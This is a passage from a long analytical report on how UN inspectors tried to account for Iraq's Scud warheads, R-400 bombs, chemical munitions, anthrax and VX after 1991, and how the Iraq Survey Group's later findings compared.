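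Others outside the inspectorates drew firmer conclusions. The US Department of Defense wrote that by 1996 UNSCOM had concluded that Iraq had built 80 Scud-like missiles that inspectors could not find. The number matches the 80 combustion chambers, so it may originally have been a count of engine parts, not missiles. In October 2002 the CIA wrote that "discrepancies" in Iraq's declarations suggested that it had kept a small force of extended-range Scuds. Glen Rangwala's *Claims and evaluations of Iraq's proscribed weapons* reproduces the passage.

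On 25 February 2003 Iraq said it would hand over engine fragments that it had earlier withheld because UNSCOM wanted to analyse them abroad. On 3 March it proposed recounting the warheads and digging jointly at the destruction sites, and named eight people who it said had moved and destroyed the warheads. UNMOVIC could not yet tell whether any of this would help.

### The warheads for chemical and biological agents

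Iraq had also made "special" warheads, each with a canister for about 150 litres of chemical or biological agent. It declared 30 in 1991 and handed them over to UNSCOM. In 1992 it declared 45 more, which it said it had destroyed in the summer of 1991. UNSCOM verified from the remains that 43 to 45 of these had been destroyed, so it could account for at least 73 of the 75 declared warheads.

The weak point was Iraq's own figure of 75 warheads. Soon after Kamal's defection, General Ra'ad, who had run the main missile project, told UNSCOM about an order for 75 containers and a later one for 25 more, and said that the order had been fulfilled. At the end of September 1995 Al-Saadi, then acting head of the military industries, gave the total as 75, with 50 chemical and 25 biological warheads. In 1997 he said that UNSCOM had been given the higher figure by mistake. If Ra'ad was right, 25 warheads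 were never included in the balance.

Inspectors looked for a way to check the number of warheads without relying on Iraqi officials. Each warhead contained structural rings, many of them imported, so the number of rings might have shown how many warheads Iraq could have built. At least 16 to 30 rings were missing. Some rings had arrived unfinished and could fit either a warhead or the body of a missile. Iraq still had several thousand rings in 1998, but it used about half of them in its new Al Samoud 2 missile while the inspectors were away. UNMOVIC judged that an accurate count was no longer possible.

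The wreckage was also less reliable than it looked. Iraq admitted that it had added nose cones to one destruction site so that the number of warheads there would match its declaration. UNSCOM found no remains of biological warheads until Iraq admitted its biological weapons programme in 1995. This suggested that some of these warheads still existed after the summer of 1991, as did the remains of 15 warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed all at once. An Iraqi minister promised in July 1998 to investigate, but had produced nothing by the time the inspectors left. According to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned*, UNSCOM inspectors first checked the warhead fragments in 1992 but did not sample them thoroughly until 1998.

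### What Iraq's own papers contained

The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led body that searched occupied Iraq from 2003, recovered papers in which Iraqi officials had tried to work out for themselves what had happened to the Scuds. The UN had reportedly never seen these papers. They listed the serial number and fate of all 819 missiles, with one summary marked "Declaration" and another marked "Facts". The "Facts" summary accounted for only 816, one fewer than UNSCOM had accepted.

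The Survey Group also found that Iraq had probably put together its account of the secret destruction by interviewing more than 100 soldiers and others who said they had seen what became of the missiles, without matching serial numbers. The Survey Group thought this method so prone to error that Iraq should probably not have given the result to the UN as its official position.

The three missing missiles illustrate how errors arose:

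- A diary recorded that an engine numbered 878426 had flown in a test in December 1990. Its remains later turned up among the debris of 1991, and laboratory tests showed that it had never fired. The Iraqi papers explained that the engine of missile 853667 had taken its place, so that missile was used up in the test.
- A warhead linked to missile 853648 appeared among the debris in 1992. When the debris was checked again in 1996, nobody could find it.
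- Inspectors of the debris in 1992 also came across a nozzle with a damaged number, of which only 8, 2 and 16 were legible. They guessed at two possible numbers, but Iraq had never received missiles with either. By 1996 the nozzle had disappeared as well. The Iraqi papers linked it to missile 866417.

The Survey Group accepted the first explanation but judged the accounts of the other two missiles incomplete. Although its staff could use captured documents, had access to the whole country and worked without an Iraqi government to obstruct them, they could not fully account for two missiles, the same number UNSCOM had left unresolved in 1997.

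In 1996 Iraq declared a breakdown of its 819 imported warheads to the UN, and it repeated that breakdown in 2002. An Iraqi document from December 1997 gave a different one.

| What happened to the imported Scud warheads | Declared to the UN | Internal Iraqi document |
|---|---|---|
| Fired at Iran | 516 | 516 |
| Fired in tests and training | 57 | 57 |
| Fired in the 1991 war | 88 | 87 |
| Destroyed by Iraq alone | 119 | 118 |
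| Destroyed under UN supervision | 17 | 17 |
| Special warheads destroyed by UNSCOM's chemical team | 19 | 22 |
| Returned to the Soviet Union | 2 | 2 |
| Used for analysis | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 819 | 819 |

Both columns add up to 819, so a correct total did not prove that the entries were right. The Survey Group believed the internal version but could not verify it. The group explained that during the destruction people had lost track of which warheads were imported and which were Iraqi, and that nobody had reconciled the two. Such a mix-up could explain a wrong split between the two types, but not, by itself, why remains of about 50 warheads were missing.

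The internal document cited two papers, dated July and October 1991, for the 118 warheads that Iraq destroyed on its own. Yet Iraq told the Security Council in a November 1997 letter, which UNSCOM quoted, that the destruction was "entirely unrecorded" because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". UNSCOM was right that some records existed, although these would not have filled the gap.

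None of this led the Survey Group to conclude that Iraq had hidden a missile force. Paul Kerr reported in *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain* that the group's final account upheld the finding that Iraq had possessed no prohibited weapons.

### The R-400 bombs

Iraq developed the R-400 in 1990 so that aircraft could drop chemical weapons from low altitude, out of reach of modern air defences. It fitted an Iraqi-made steel body with the parachute tail of an imported conventional bomb. In August 1990 it ordered 200 more bodies for biological agents, lined with epoxy and marked with a black stripe, and called this version the R-400A. These features did not reliably identify biological bombs, since Iraq said that 25 bombs meant for aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, had neither.

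In 1992 Iraq declared that it had made 1,200 R-400 bombs. After it admitted the biological weapons programme in 1995, the total rose to 1,550, including 157 that it said it had filled with biological agents. UNSCOM could not work out the true number itself. Iraq said it had destroyed the inventory that listed the bombs by serial number and contents. It also said it had melted down rejected and surplus bombs at the factory, but the one document it produced did not mention R-400s. UNMOVIC put the number unaccounted for at 300 to 350 or more.

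UNSCOM tried to set an upper limit on the number of bombs by counting the parachute tails, since every bomb needed one. Iraq supplied figures for the tails, but UNSCOM left before it could check them on the ground. The limit would in any case have applied only to bombs already made, because UNMOVIC thought Iraq probably still had spare tails from conventional bombs and could easily build new bodies.

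Iraq said it had destroyed all the filled biological bombs at the Al Azzizziyah firing range. UNSCOM dug there in 1997 and found three intact bombs and fragments of about 20 others, then stopped because unexploded munitions made the work too dangerous. In February 2003, under threat of war, Iraq began digging again and invited UNMOVIC to watch. Iraq first reported two complete bombs and remains it counted as 118 more, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). By 3 March the diggers had recovered eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 fragments.

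UNMOVIC did not expect this to settle the matter. The base plates of the biological and chemical versions were indistinguishable, and might be the same as those of the imported conventional bomb, so a plate in the pit did not show that a biological bomb had lain there. Some fragments did have the stripe or the lining, but the digging could not show how many bombs Iraq had made. It also could not explain a photograph of R-400As at the Al Walid airbase in October 1991. Iraq said that these bombs had never been there and that it had destroyed all of them by August.

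The digging still produced the best evidence Iraq had offered on these bombs. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives UNMOVIC's count of May 2003 as 104 bombs. With the 24 from UNSCOM's excavation, that made 128 of the 157. UNMOVIC's *A summary of Iraq's chemical and biological munitions* (2004) records that two of the intact bombs contained fragments of anthrax DNA and the chemicals Iraq used to neutralise the agent. Both findings fit Iraq's account. But even recovering every bomb at the range could have closed less than half of the gap of 300 to 350 bombs, and Iraq began the work only weeks before the invasion.

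### The Air Force document

In July 1998 an UNSCOM team found an Iraqi document, later known as the Air Force document, that listed the chemical munitions used in the 1980s. Iraqi officials took it from the chief inspector and refused to return it, although the Security Council demanded that they do so. Iraq eventually gave UNMOVIC a copy.

Iraq had declared that its aircraft dropped about 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988. The document gave about 13,000. UNMOVIC put the difference at 6,526 bombs.

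The figure of 6,526 bombs came from records, not from a count in a depot. As in the invented example of the 100 bombs, a log showing that fewer bombs were dropped in the war had widened the gap in the material balance. The bombs that Iraq had not dropped must have been left over in 1991, and no record showed what became of them. The report circulated by Türk and van Walsum had already warned in 1999 that the discrepancy invalidated the starting point of UNSCOM's accounting for the weapons that remained in 1991.

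The public soon heard a larger-sounding version. The Irish news site BreakingNews.ie listed, among the inspectors' points, 6,500 unaccounted-for bombs containing about 1,000 tons of chemical agent. The 1,000 tons was the agent in those same bombs, about 150 kilograms each, so if no bombs had been left over, there was no leftover agent either.

Iraq replied that one of its officers had compiled the document in 1995 and that it was incomplete because it left out three airbases whose records had been destroyed when the bases were occupied in 1991. This would explain why the document had a lower total than the declaration, but the explanation again relied on records that no longer existed. UNMOVIC was still reviewing it in March 2003 and asked for the officer's name and whereabouts so it could question him.

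Iraq's seizure of the document had made it look incriminating. An official hiding thousands of bombs would have had reason to take it, but so might one who feared how inspectors would interpret a true but incomplete list.

According to Kerr, the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report stated that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons, a general conclusion that covers these bombs and the R-400s. The group also judged that Iraq's ability to produce chemical munitions on a large scale had ended with the 1991 war, so Iraq is unlikely to have rebuilt such an arsenal later.

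### How a small gap stays open

A gap in a material balance is the difference between large totals, so it includes the errors in all of them. Iraq said it had filled about 70,000 artillery shells with chemical agents, mainly mustard, a liquid that blisters the skin and lungs. It could not account for 550 of them. A one per cent error in the total would be 700 shells, more than the number missing.

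Iraq first said that it had lost the 550 shells shortly after the 1991 war, and then gave other explanations. In March 2003 an Iraqi commission reported that the gap might have arisen because the declaration used approximate figures. This explanation was plausible, but UNMOVIC had no complete records to test it against. UNMOVIC also could not dismiss the shells as harmless. Iraq had claimed that the mustard would have decayed long ago, but a dozen shells recovered in 1997 and 1998 still held mustard that was 94 to 97 per cent pure.

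The cheater's dilemma also affected Iraq's figures. Its total of 1,550 R-400 bombs may well have been closer to the truth than its earlier figure of 1,200, since Iraq gave it after admitting a programme it had previously denied. But UNMOVIC cited the change as a reason to have little confidence in either figure.

Honesty alone might not have let Iraq close the gaps, because its own officials did not know where everything was. In January 2003 inspectors found 12 empty chemical rocket warheads in a storehouse, where Iraq said it had overlooked them since 1991. UNMOVIC took this as a possible sign that Iraq had no complete inventory of such weapons. Iraq then set up a commission to look for more. The commission reported four at another depot, where inspectors found two others. The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, argued in April 2003 that inspectors might not have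 been able to resolve some of the remaining doubts by building up an account of the programmes and checking it. It recommended further measures to build confidence and security. UNMOVIC warned in 2004 that more leftover munitions might turn up.

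## Anthrax and VX: agents poured away without records

Iraq said that it had poured away its bulk anthrax and the last of its VX, a nerve agent, after Kamal's order of July 1991, and that it had no complete records of doing so. Inspectors could count the base plates of bombs blown up in pits even years later, but liquid emptied into the desert left only traces in the soil. They could show that some agent had gone into the ground at a particular place, but had little hope of showing how much. They also did not know how much Iraq had made, so they had no firm figure for either side of the material balance.

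### What Iraq could have made

Iraq declared that it had produced 8,445 litres of anthrax, 20 at a research site at Al Salman in 1989 and the other 8,425 at Al Hakam, its main production plant, in 1990. It denied making any in 1991 or at any other site. An annual report from Al Hakam supported the figure for 1990, and UNSCOM found that report credible. Inspectors had no evidence as strong for the first two weeks of 1991, just before the war began.

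UNSCOM could not verify the total, so it estimated how much anthrax Iraq could have made. Its estimate was about 22,000 to 39,000 litres based on the capacity of the equipment it believed the programme had, and about 15,000 to 25,000 litres based on the growth medium (the nutrient in which bacteria multiply) that Iraq could not account for. UNMOVIC repeated both ranges in its working document of March 2003.

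Subtracting Iraq's declaration from the equipment estimate gives a very large gap:

- 22,000 − 8,445 = 13,555 litres
- 39,000 − 8,445 = 30,555 litres

The figure of 13,555 to 30,555 litres is the extra anthrax Iraq would have made if it had used its equipment as fully as UNSCOM thought possible. Treating this as a hidden stock assumes that Iraq did use the equipment that fully, had enough growth medium, spent the time on anthrax rather than other agents, and kept the product afterwards. The subtraction provides no evidence for any of these assumptions.

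UNSCOM's other estimate suggests that Iraq could not have made 39,000 litres, the top figure. Even if all the missing medium had gone into undeclared anthrax, it would have yielded at most 25,000 litres by that estimate. Adding the 8,445 litres Iraq declared gives 33,445 litres.

The same equipment also made botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. Iraq said that by August 1990 it had produced about 14,000 litres of the toxin but only 170 litres of anthrax. Because a vessel could not make both at once, the amount of toxin Iraq had made limited how much anthrax it could have made. UNMOVIC therefore wanted full records of the toxin, although it thought that any left from 1991 would have lost most of its potency.

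Small changes of wording turned "could have made" into "has". In December 2002 Blix was still describing what the inspectors did not know. He said there was not enough evidence that Iraq had limited its anthrax output to 8,500 litres, the declared figure rounded up, according to UN News' *Iraqi declaration leaves many questions unanswered, UN experts tell Security Council*. He said more generally that without evidence "one cannot have confidence that there do not remain weapons of mass destruction". Iraq was thus being asked to prove that it had not made more.

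In *Briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003) warned in February against jumping to the conclusion that unaccounted-for chemical agent existed. But readers can easily mistake a specific number of litres for an actual stock. US Secretary of State Colin Powell dwelt on the anthrax threat in his speech to the Council that month. Two years later, after searches of occupied Iraq had found no stockpile, The Washington Times (2005) still wrote of "the missing anthrax". The phrase implies that there had been undeclared anthrax. There probably had been, but the evidence for it did not come from the subtraction.

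### UNMOVIC's "strong presumption"

On 27 January 2003 Blix told the Council that there were "strong indications" that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared and had kept some of it after the declared destruction date, according to the text in The Independent. On 6 March UNMOVIC set out the reasoning in its working document, in five steps that each contain an inference. It concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax "was not destroyed and may still exist".

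1. **Iraq made anthrax in January 1991.** UNSCOM had found traces of anthrax on two vessels and a mobile tank at a vaccine plant at Al Daura, where Iraq said it had made only botulinum toxin. The Al Hakam report indicated that the vaccine plant had made no anthrax in 1990. UNMOVIC inferred that the plant had probably made it between 1 and 15 January 1991. A senior scientist there said that the vessels had been running in those weeks but could not say what they were producing. Iraq also had a motive, since it was planning an aircraft weapon that would have needed over 24,000 litres and had only about 3,400 litres left after filling its bombs and warheads.

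2. **The undeclared amount was about 7,000 litres.** UNMOVIC had "credible information", which it did not describe, that Iraq had held 7,000 litres more biological agent at the time of the war than it declared. It calculated that Al Hakam and the vaccine plant could together have made about that much anthrax in two weeks. Iraq had also reported the loss or theft of more than enough of one growth ingredient. UNMOVIC had to infer that Al Hakam was running in January and that all the extra agent was anthrax.

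3. **Iraq moved the bulk agent away from Al Hakam before the war.** Iraqi establishments had orders to evacuate all dangerous materials by 15 January. Al Hakam had moved equipment and growth medium, so UNMOVIC thought it logical that it had moved the agent too. Other undisclosed information led it to estimate that Iraq had kept about 21,000 litres of agent elsewhere, about half of it anthrax.

4. **Iraq did not bring the agent back to Al Hakam to destroy it.** Inspectors had arrived in Iraq by early June 1991, and staff at Al Hakam were busy removing the signs of its past. Bringing anthrax back in July would have carried a high risk of discovery. UNMOVIC therefore thought it "highly probable" that the destruction Iraq had declared there did not take place. This was an inference from what a sensible official would have done.

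5. **Iraq did not destroy the agent anywhere else.** UNMOVIC offered no evidence for this step. Its text goes straight from the doubtful destruction at Al Hakam to the presumption that the anthrax had survived.

The figure of 10,000 litres fits the earlier steps. By Iraq's own account, about 3,400 litres were left in bulk, and adding the undeclared 7,000 gives 10,400.

UNMOVIC did not attach probabilities to its steps, but invented ones show how small doubts add up. If each of the first four steps is 90 per cent likely, given the ones before it, all four together are about 66 per cent likely (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the fifth is 50 per cent likely, given the first four, the conclusion is about 33 per cent likely. Someone who judged each step separately could find four of them convincing and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

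At the fifth step, the inspectors relied on the burden of proof because they lacked evidence. The Security Council's rules required Iraq to account for anthrax that it had probably made, and entitled the inspectors to presume that the anthrax still existed until Iraq did so. In its list of requests, UNMOVIC allowed that Iraq might have destroyed the agent later than it had declared, and asked for proof if it had. A reader who saw only the conclusion could easily mistake the presumption for an estimate based on evidence of a stock.

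Iraq also had little chance to rebut the second and third steps. UNMOVIC had left some sensitive information out of the document, so Iraqi officials could not see what they had to answer, and outsiders could not judge how good that information was.

Iraq's conduct made it easier to believe that a stock of anthrax had survived. Its declaration of December 2002 left out growth medium that it had acknowledged to the Amorim panel in 1999. Blix said the omission appeared deliberate because someone had renumbered the pages, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, part of the British Iraq Inquiry's report. He said the medium was enough to produce about 5,000 litres of anthrax. But inspectors already had the earlier version, so the omission could not have hidden the medium from them and was better evidence of bad faith than of a surviving stock.

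### What samples could show

Iraq told UNSCOM where it had poured away its anthrax, including dump sites at Al Hakam. UNSCOM took samples there in 1996, and laboratories found raised levels of anthrax spores, some still alive. UNSCOM did not think these results were enough to confirm how much Iraq had destroyed, or where and when.

In 2003 a laboratory working for UNMOVIC compared those samples with liquid from two biological bombs that Iraq had just dug up. It found the same strain in both, the one Iraq said it had used for weapons, according to UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003). UNMOVIC said that these results were consistent with Iraq's statements and showed that some of the weapons and agents "were indeed destroyed" where Iraq had declared. But the tests could not show how much agent Iraq had dumped.

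Samples could also miss anthrax. Inspectors first visited Al Hakam in September 1991 and took samples from several pieces of equipment. One outside laboratory tested them and reported finding no biological agents, according to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*. Iraq later said the plant had produced thousands of litres of anthrax in 1990. Iraq had removed documents, reconfigured equipment and decontaminated buildings at all its production sites before the first biological inspectors arrived.

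The inspectors found Al Hakam odd because it had air defences and bunker-like buildings, Iraq had built it in great haste, and its supposed civilian products made little economic sense. But the inspectors assumed nobody would produce dangerous germs in a plant with such weak safety precautions. Iraq later said it had accepted the risk.

Inspectors had even less reason to suspect the vaccine plant. They visited it from 1991 to 1995, recognised that it could make biological agents, and concluded that it was legitimate. They did not sample its equipment extensively until after Iraq had admitted using it. When they found the traces of anthrax, UNSCOM had two of the three contaminated items destroyed. Another sampling mission in November 1996 detected nothing on the remaining equipment.

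Foreign governments did no better at finding the plants. They told the inspectors about a number of suspected sites, but none of those the inspectors visited turned out to belong to the biological programme. Their lists did not include Al Hakam, the vaccine plant or Al Fudaliyah, where Iraq had made another toxin.

A negative result from one round of sampling at a plant its owners had cleaned was weak evidence that the plant had never made anthrax, because the chance of detection was too low. A positive result was much more informative, although UNMOVIC cautioned that laboratories could report false positives as well as false negatives. It recommended wider sampling and using more than one laboratory.

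Even an exact count of the litres would not have settled the matter, because bacteria can be regrown from a small culture. Iraq said it had imported 103 vials of reference cultures, used 13, and handed over the other 90 unopened. UNMOVIC judged it virtually impossible to trace everything Iraqi staff had grown from the opened vials and passed on. It treated these cultures as part of the residual uncertainty that only continued monitoring could address.

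### The anthrax near the palace

After the invasion, Rihab Rashid Taha, the microbiologist who had run Al Hakam, gave American interrogators a different account of the destruction. According to The Washington Times, she said her staff had removed anthrax from the plant in April 1991 and kept it in a bungalow at Radwaniyah, west of Baghdad, where Saddam had one of his main palaces. Later that year, she said, they chemically deactivated it and dumped it near the palace, on land surrounded by Special Republican Guard barracks. Rod Barton, an Australian microbiologist who took part in the interrogations, dated the dumping to July 1991, when the order to destroy the weapons went out.

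When Iraq finally disclosed its biological weapons in 1995, the staff involved decided not to declare where they had moved or destroyed bulk agent, according to *Bulk BW Agents*, an annex on biological warfare agents in the Iraq Survey Group's final report. They said they concealed the Radwaniyah site mainly because they were afraid to tell the regime that they had left anthrax within sight of a palace.

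The scientists' silence is understandable, because telling the truth would have put them at personal risk, while any benefit, such as an end to sanctions, would have gone to the whole country. The risk also grew with time, because by 2003 a scientist who confessed would have had to admit both the dumping and twelve years of hiding it from Saddam's officials, during which Iraq had given the UN a false account. Colleagues who could have confirmed the story were also guilty and had the same reason to deny it.

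UNMOVIC hoped to get such information from private interviews. Blix (2003) reported in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* that by 7 March 2003 the commission had asked 38 people for interviews without Iraqi officials present, and that 10 had accepted its terms, 7 of them in the previous week. He said undue influence was difficult to rule out inside Iraq and that UNMOVIC would soon ask to interview people abroad. Leaving the country might have protected scientists from reprisals, but probably not their relatives and colleagues at home.

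A denial from such a witness could not help the inspectors tell whether anthrax had been hidden or destroyed. Someone hiding 10,000 litres of it and someone who had poured it out next to a palace would both say that Iraq had made no undeclared anthrax.

The government may not have known the truth either. The Iraq Survey Group had evidence that Ahmad Murtada, the official who answered to Kamal for biological weapons, knew about the undeclared dumping, but he denied it. The group did not establish whether Al-Saadi or the higher committee knew. If they did not, Iraq's negotiators believed the false account they were defending in 2003. Even if Saddam had then decided to cooperate fully, the people who had done the dumping would have had to trust him not to punish them before the truth could come out.

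The new account fits only part of what UNMOVIC had inferred.

| UNMOVIC's inference, March 2003 | What witnesses and the Iraq Survey Group said after the invasion |
|---|---|
| Iraq made anthrax in January 1991 | A former researcher said that Al Hakam produced agent until the day before the war and that the vaccine plant also made anthrax |
| The undeclared amount was about 7,000 litres | The group judged that Iraq had probably failed to declare "thousands of liters" |
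| Bulk agent left Al Hakam before the war | Taha dated the move to April 1991, after the war |
| Iraq did not bring the agent back to Al Hakam to destroy it | Taha's staff dumped anthrax at Radwaniyah, and other witnesses named two more places |
| Iraq did not destroy it elsewhere, so it may still exist | The group saw "only a very small chance" that Iraq had kept any until 2003 |

On this evidence, UNMOVIC was probably right that Iraq had made more anthrax than it admitted and had not destroyed all of it at Al Hakam. The fifth step of its argument was wrong, and UNMOVIC had given no evidence for it.

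The production claim rests mainly on people who had worked in or near the programme. One of them told the Survey Group that Iraq had used growth medium it declared "lost" to make the undeclared anthrax. An assistant manager of the vaccine plant remembered secret work there from July 1990 to July 1991, with a smell of growth medium two or three times a week. Some of that work was toxin production that Iraq had declared, but the smell continued outside the declared months. The group repeatedly tried to confirm the claim by interviewing people who should have known, but obtained no further information or physical evidence.

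The evidence for the dumping is also incomplete. The Survey Group conducted interviews and visited sites, and the accounts agree that staff disposed of anthrax in 1991 at places Iraq had not fully described. One of Taha's assistants had already told UN inspectors in 1997 that he had emptied tanks of anthrax in the desert near An Nibai in July 1991. Another scientist told the group that Iraq had destroyed three tons at Al Aziziyah, which the group took to be only part of the undeclared total. But the annex gives no quantity for Radwaniyah or An Nibai, so nobody could add up the disposals and compare them with what Iraq had made. The group acknowledged that it had no evidence either that Iraq had kept the undeclared anthrax or that it had destroyed all of it.

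*The Washington Times* wrote that the mystery "appears to have been resolved", which is a little stronger than this evidence allows. The UN's agreement adds less support than it seems to, because UNMOVIC and the Survey Group partly relied on each other's evidence. UNMOVIC's closing summary, *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*, said it "would appear that all bulk agent was destroyed in 1991" and noted that the Survey Group had made similar findings. It attributed the story about Radwaniyah to the Survey Group, which had cited UNMOVIC's working document for the traces at the vaccine plant.

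Even so, the account of the dumping is more credible than the alternative. It explains why Iraq's story about Al Hakam did not add up, it gives the witnesses a believable reason for lying, and it is consistent with the fact that the later searches found no stock. How much was dumped at each place is still uncertain.

### VX: 3.9 tonnes or as much as 100

Iraq declared that it had made a total of 3.9 tonnes of VX. According to UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999), it supported its figure for 1988 with documents but gave no verifiable evidence for its work in 1990. According to a United Nations summary of Blix's briefing on 27 January 2003, Iraq said that it had made VX only on a pilot scale, that the agent was of poor quality, and that it had never put the agent into weapons. The only exceptions were one rocket and three bombs that it said it had filled for tests.

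In February 1998 international experts convened by UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had been able to make significant quantities of VX before January 1991, perhaps "as much as 50 to 100 tonnes", although of uncertain quality. That is roughly 13 to 26 times what Iraq declared. Like the equipment estimate for anthrax, it is an estimate of what Iraq could have made. The experts did not have enough information to conclude whether Iraq had put VX into weapons.

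Iraq had maintained that the special missile warheads it destroyed in 1991 had never held chemical agents, and that their containers had been in contact only with alcohols. In April and May 1998 UNSCOM took remnants of the warheads for analysis. The tests found breakdown products of VX and another chemical linked to it, which suggested that some of the warheads had held VX. Iraq disputed the authenticity of the results.

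Laboratories then analysed a second set of samples. One laboratory reported that a single sample contained a substance that forms when nerve agents decay. The substance could also have come from the ingredients of such agents or, some experts thought, from a detergent. Two other laboratories found no trace of nerve agent.

UNSCOM brought experts together again in October 1998. They concluded that the VX breakdown products conflicted with Iraq's declaration. They also noted that all three laboratories had found chemicals left over from decontamination, which Iraq's explanation about alcohols did not account for. The laboratories agreed that the containers had held something Iraq had not declared and had then been cleaned, but disagreed about whether that substance was VX.

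If the positive results were right, Iraq had lied about putting VX into weapons and probably had a more successful programme than it admitted. But the VX had been inside warheads that were now scrap, so the results could not show that Iraq still had any. They mattered to the inspectors mainly because they undermined the declaration on which every other figure for VX depended. Kamal's statement that Iraq had filled bombs with VX also cast doubt on that declaration.

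To support its account, Iraq pointed out that its storage inventories listed no weapons filled with VX and no VX produced after April 1990. UNMOVIC replied that the inventories did not cover every place where Iraq could have stored chemical weapons. More seriously, they omitted the VX that Iraq itself said it had made in 1990, which should have appeared in a list dated 31 December of that year. The inventories therefore could not show that Iraq had no other VX.

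UNMOVIC did not accept the experts' highest figures. Its information suggested that Iraq had not produced VX on an industrial scale in late 1988 or in 1989, when Iraq apparently had no military need for the agent. UNMOVIC also doubted that Iraq had made significant quantities of a purer version before the war. But it could not reconcile the figures for any of the key ingredients. For one of them, UNSCOM had destroyed more than Iraq said it had available. Iraq was unlikely to have been hiding material that UNSCOM had already destroyed, so its totals could also be too low because of poor accounting, an omission or both.

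UNMOVIC also wrote that "it would have made no sense" for Iraq to hide a programme that it considered a failure and did not plan to resume. On this view, Iraq's concealment suggested that the programme had been more successful than Iraq claimed, or that Iraq wanted to restart it. The cheater's dilemma weakens this inference, because it led Iraqi officials to hide even things of no military value, so the concealment was poor evidence of how much VX Iraq had made.

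The file would have been hard to close, as one of UNMOVIC's tasks for Iraq shows. Iraq had to present credible evidence that it had made no more than two batches of VX between the second half of 1988 and the war. It could prove that two batches had existed by producing their records. To prove that there had been no third, it would have needed records complete enough to rule out an unrecorded batch, and its inventories had already turned out to be incomplete.

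### Iraq's offer to measure what was in the ground

In February 2003 Iraq proposed to measure the residues at its disposal sites. For VX, it offered a way of estimating the amount it had discarded and the amount of an ingredient it had destroyed in 1991. It suggested a similar investigation for anthrax, using what it called advanced technology. In early March the inspectors' spokesman in Baghdad, Hiro Ueki, said Iraq would soon submit its approach for both agents, according to UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (2003).

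Blix told the Council on 14 February that his experts were "not very hopeful" of establishing how much material Iraq had poured into the ground years earlier. UNMOVIC discussed the VX proposal with Iraqi officials and doubted that the method could produce a result with a reasonable margin of error. On 7 March Blix said that even if the technology could measure the anthrax at a site, the results would be "open to interpretation".

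Better soil tests could have established only how much anthrax Iraq had destroyed, while the main dispute was over how much it had made. Even if the tests at Al Hakam had confirmed every litre that Iraq said it had dumped there, UNSCOM's highest estimate of production would still have left a gap of 30,555 litres. Blix made the same point when he said that the inspectors would next have to establish how much anthrax Iraq had actually produced.

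For VX, a measurement at the site would not have answered the main question. Iraq said it had dumped 1.5 tonnes there, but UNMOVIC said it was less concerned with whether this was true than with whether the VX made in 1990 had been good enough to store. If it had been, Iraq could have made and stored more. A figure for the destroyed ingredient also would not have shown what happened to the chemicals Iraq used to make it, large amounts of which were also unaccounted for.

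Even an accurate test could have hurt Iraq's case. If Taha's account is correct, some of the anthrax was in the ground near Radwaniyah, while Iraq was offering to measure what lay at Al Hakam. The result could have come out below the declared amount, and the inspectors would reasonably have taken the shortfall as a sign that Iraq had kept the rest.

Blix thought documents and witnesses were still needed. On 12 February Iraq gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who, it said, had taken part in destroying chemical weapons materials in 1991, and Blix welcomed the list as cooperation on substance. By 7 March he had drawn a less favourable conclusion from these and other names Iraq had supplied. If Iraq could still name the participants in such detail, he said, "surely there must also remain records" of what they had destroyed. The names did not prove this, because officials could have compiled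 them by asking former colleagues, much as Iraq had apparently reconstructed the destruction of its missiles from soldiers' memories.

The inspectors left before they could interview most of these witnesses or test the proposals. The Iraq Survey Group instead searched the occupied country for any remaining weapons. Its general conclusion in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons also covers VX, and did not depend on whether Iraq had made 3.9 tonnes or 50.

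## The nuclear programme: the absence that inspectors did report

UNSCOM and UNMOVIC never came close to certifying that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons, but the IAEA came much closer to doing so for nuclear weapons. It considered the disarmament work finished by December 1998, and in March 2003 it expected to be able to assure the Security Council within two to three months that Iraq had not restarted its programme. Later searches supported the agency's conclusions. American officials still discounted its findings, which was easier to do because the agency had failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 war.

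### What the agency had missed

Before 1991 Iraq opened its declared nuclear material to the IAEA, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required. The inspectors found nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists were secretly aiming to build a first weapon in 1991. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research site. Scientists there processed irradiated reactor material three times and recovered about five grams of plutonium, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the agency's reports by the Federation of American Scientists.

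The inspectors could check what Iraq declared but had little power to look for what it left out. A state was much less likely to be caught if it built a separate plant and fed it with undeclared uranium than if it diverted declared uranium.

American intelligence had missed the scale of the programme too. Iraq had chosen electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to separate the form of uranium needed for a bomb from the heavier, more common form. Other nuclear powers had abandoned the method as slow and laborious, so American analysts never considered that Iraq might use it, according to the book chapter *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance*. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* calls the discovery that Iraq had used it the biggest shock of the post-war inspections.

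After invading Kuwait, Iraq also planned a crash programme to take the highly enriched uranium that the IAEA was monitoring and build a weapon with it within a year. Iraq never carried out the plan, and the agency learned of it only in August 1995, after Kamal's defection.

In an article on the IAEA website, the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called its rights under the cease-fire resolutions "vastly more far-reaching" than the old ones. Inspectors could now arrive without notice and take samples anywhere. With UNSCOM, they also visited "capable" sites, whose equipment would have suited weapons work even though nothing suggested that Iraq was using it that way. They had made about 85 such inspections by August 1998 and found nothing prohibited.

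### Piecing the programme together

Iraq's April 1991 declaration listed only the nuclear material the IAEA already knew about. It left out the plants that prepared uranium for enrichment, the electromagnetic separation plants, the centrifuge sites and the places where Iraq was developing the bomb.

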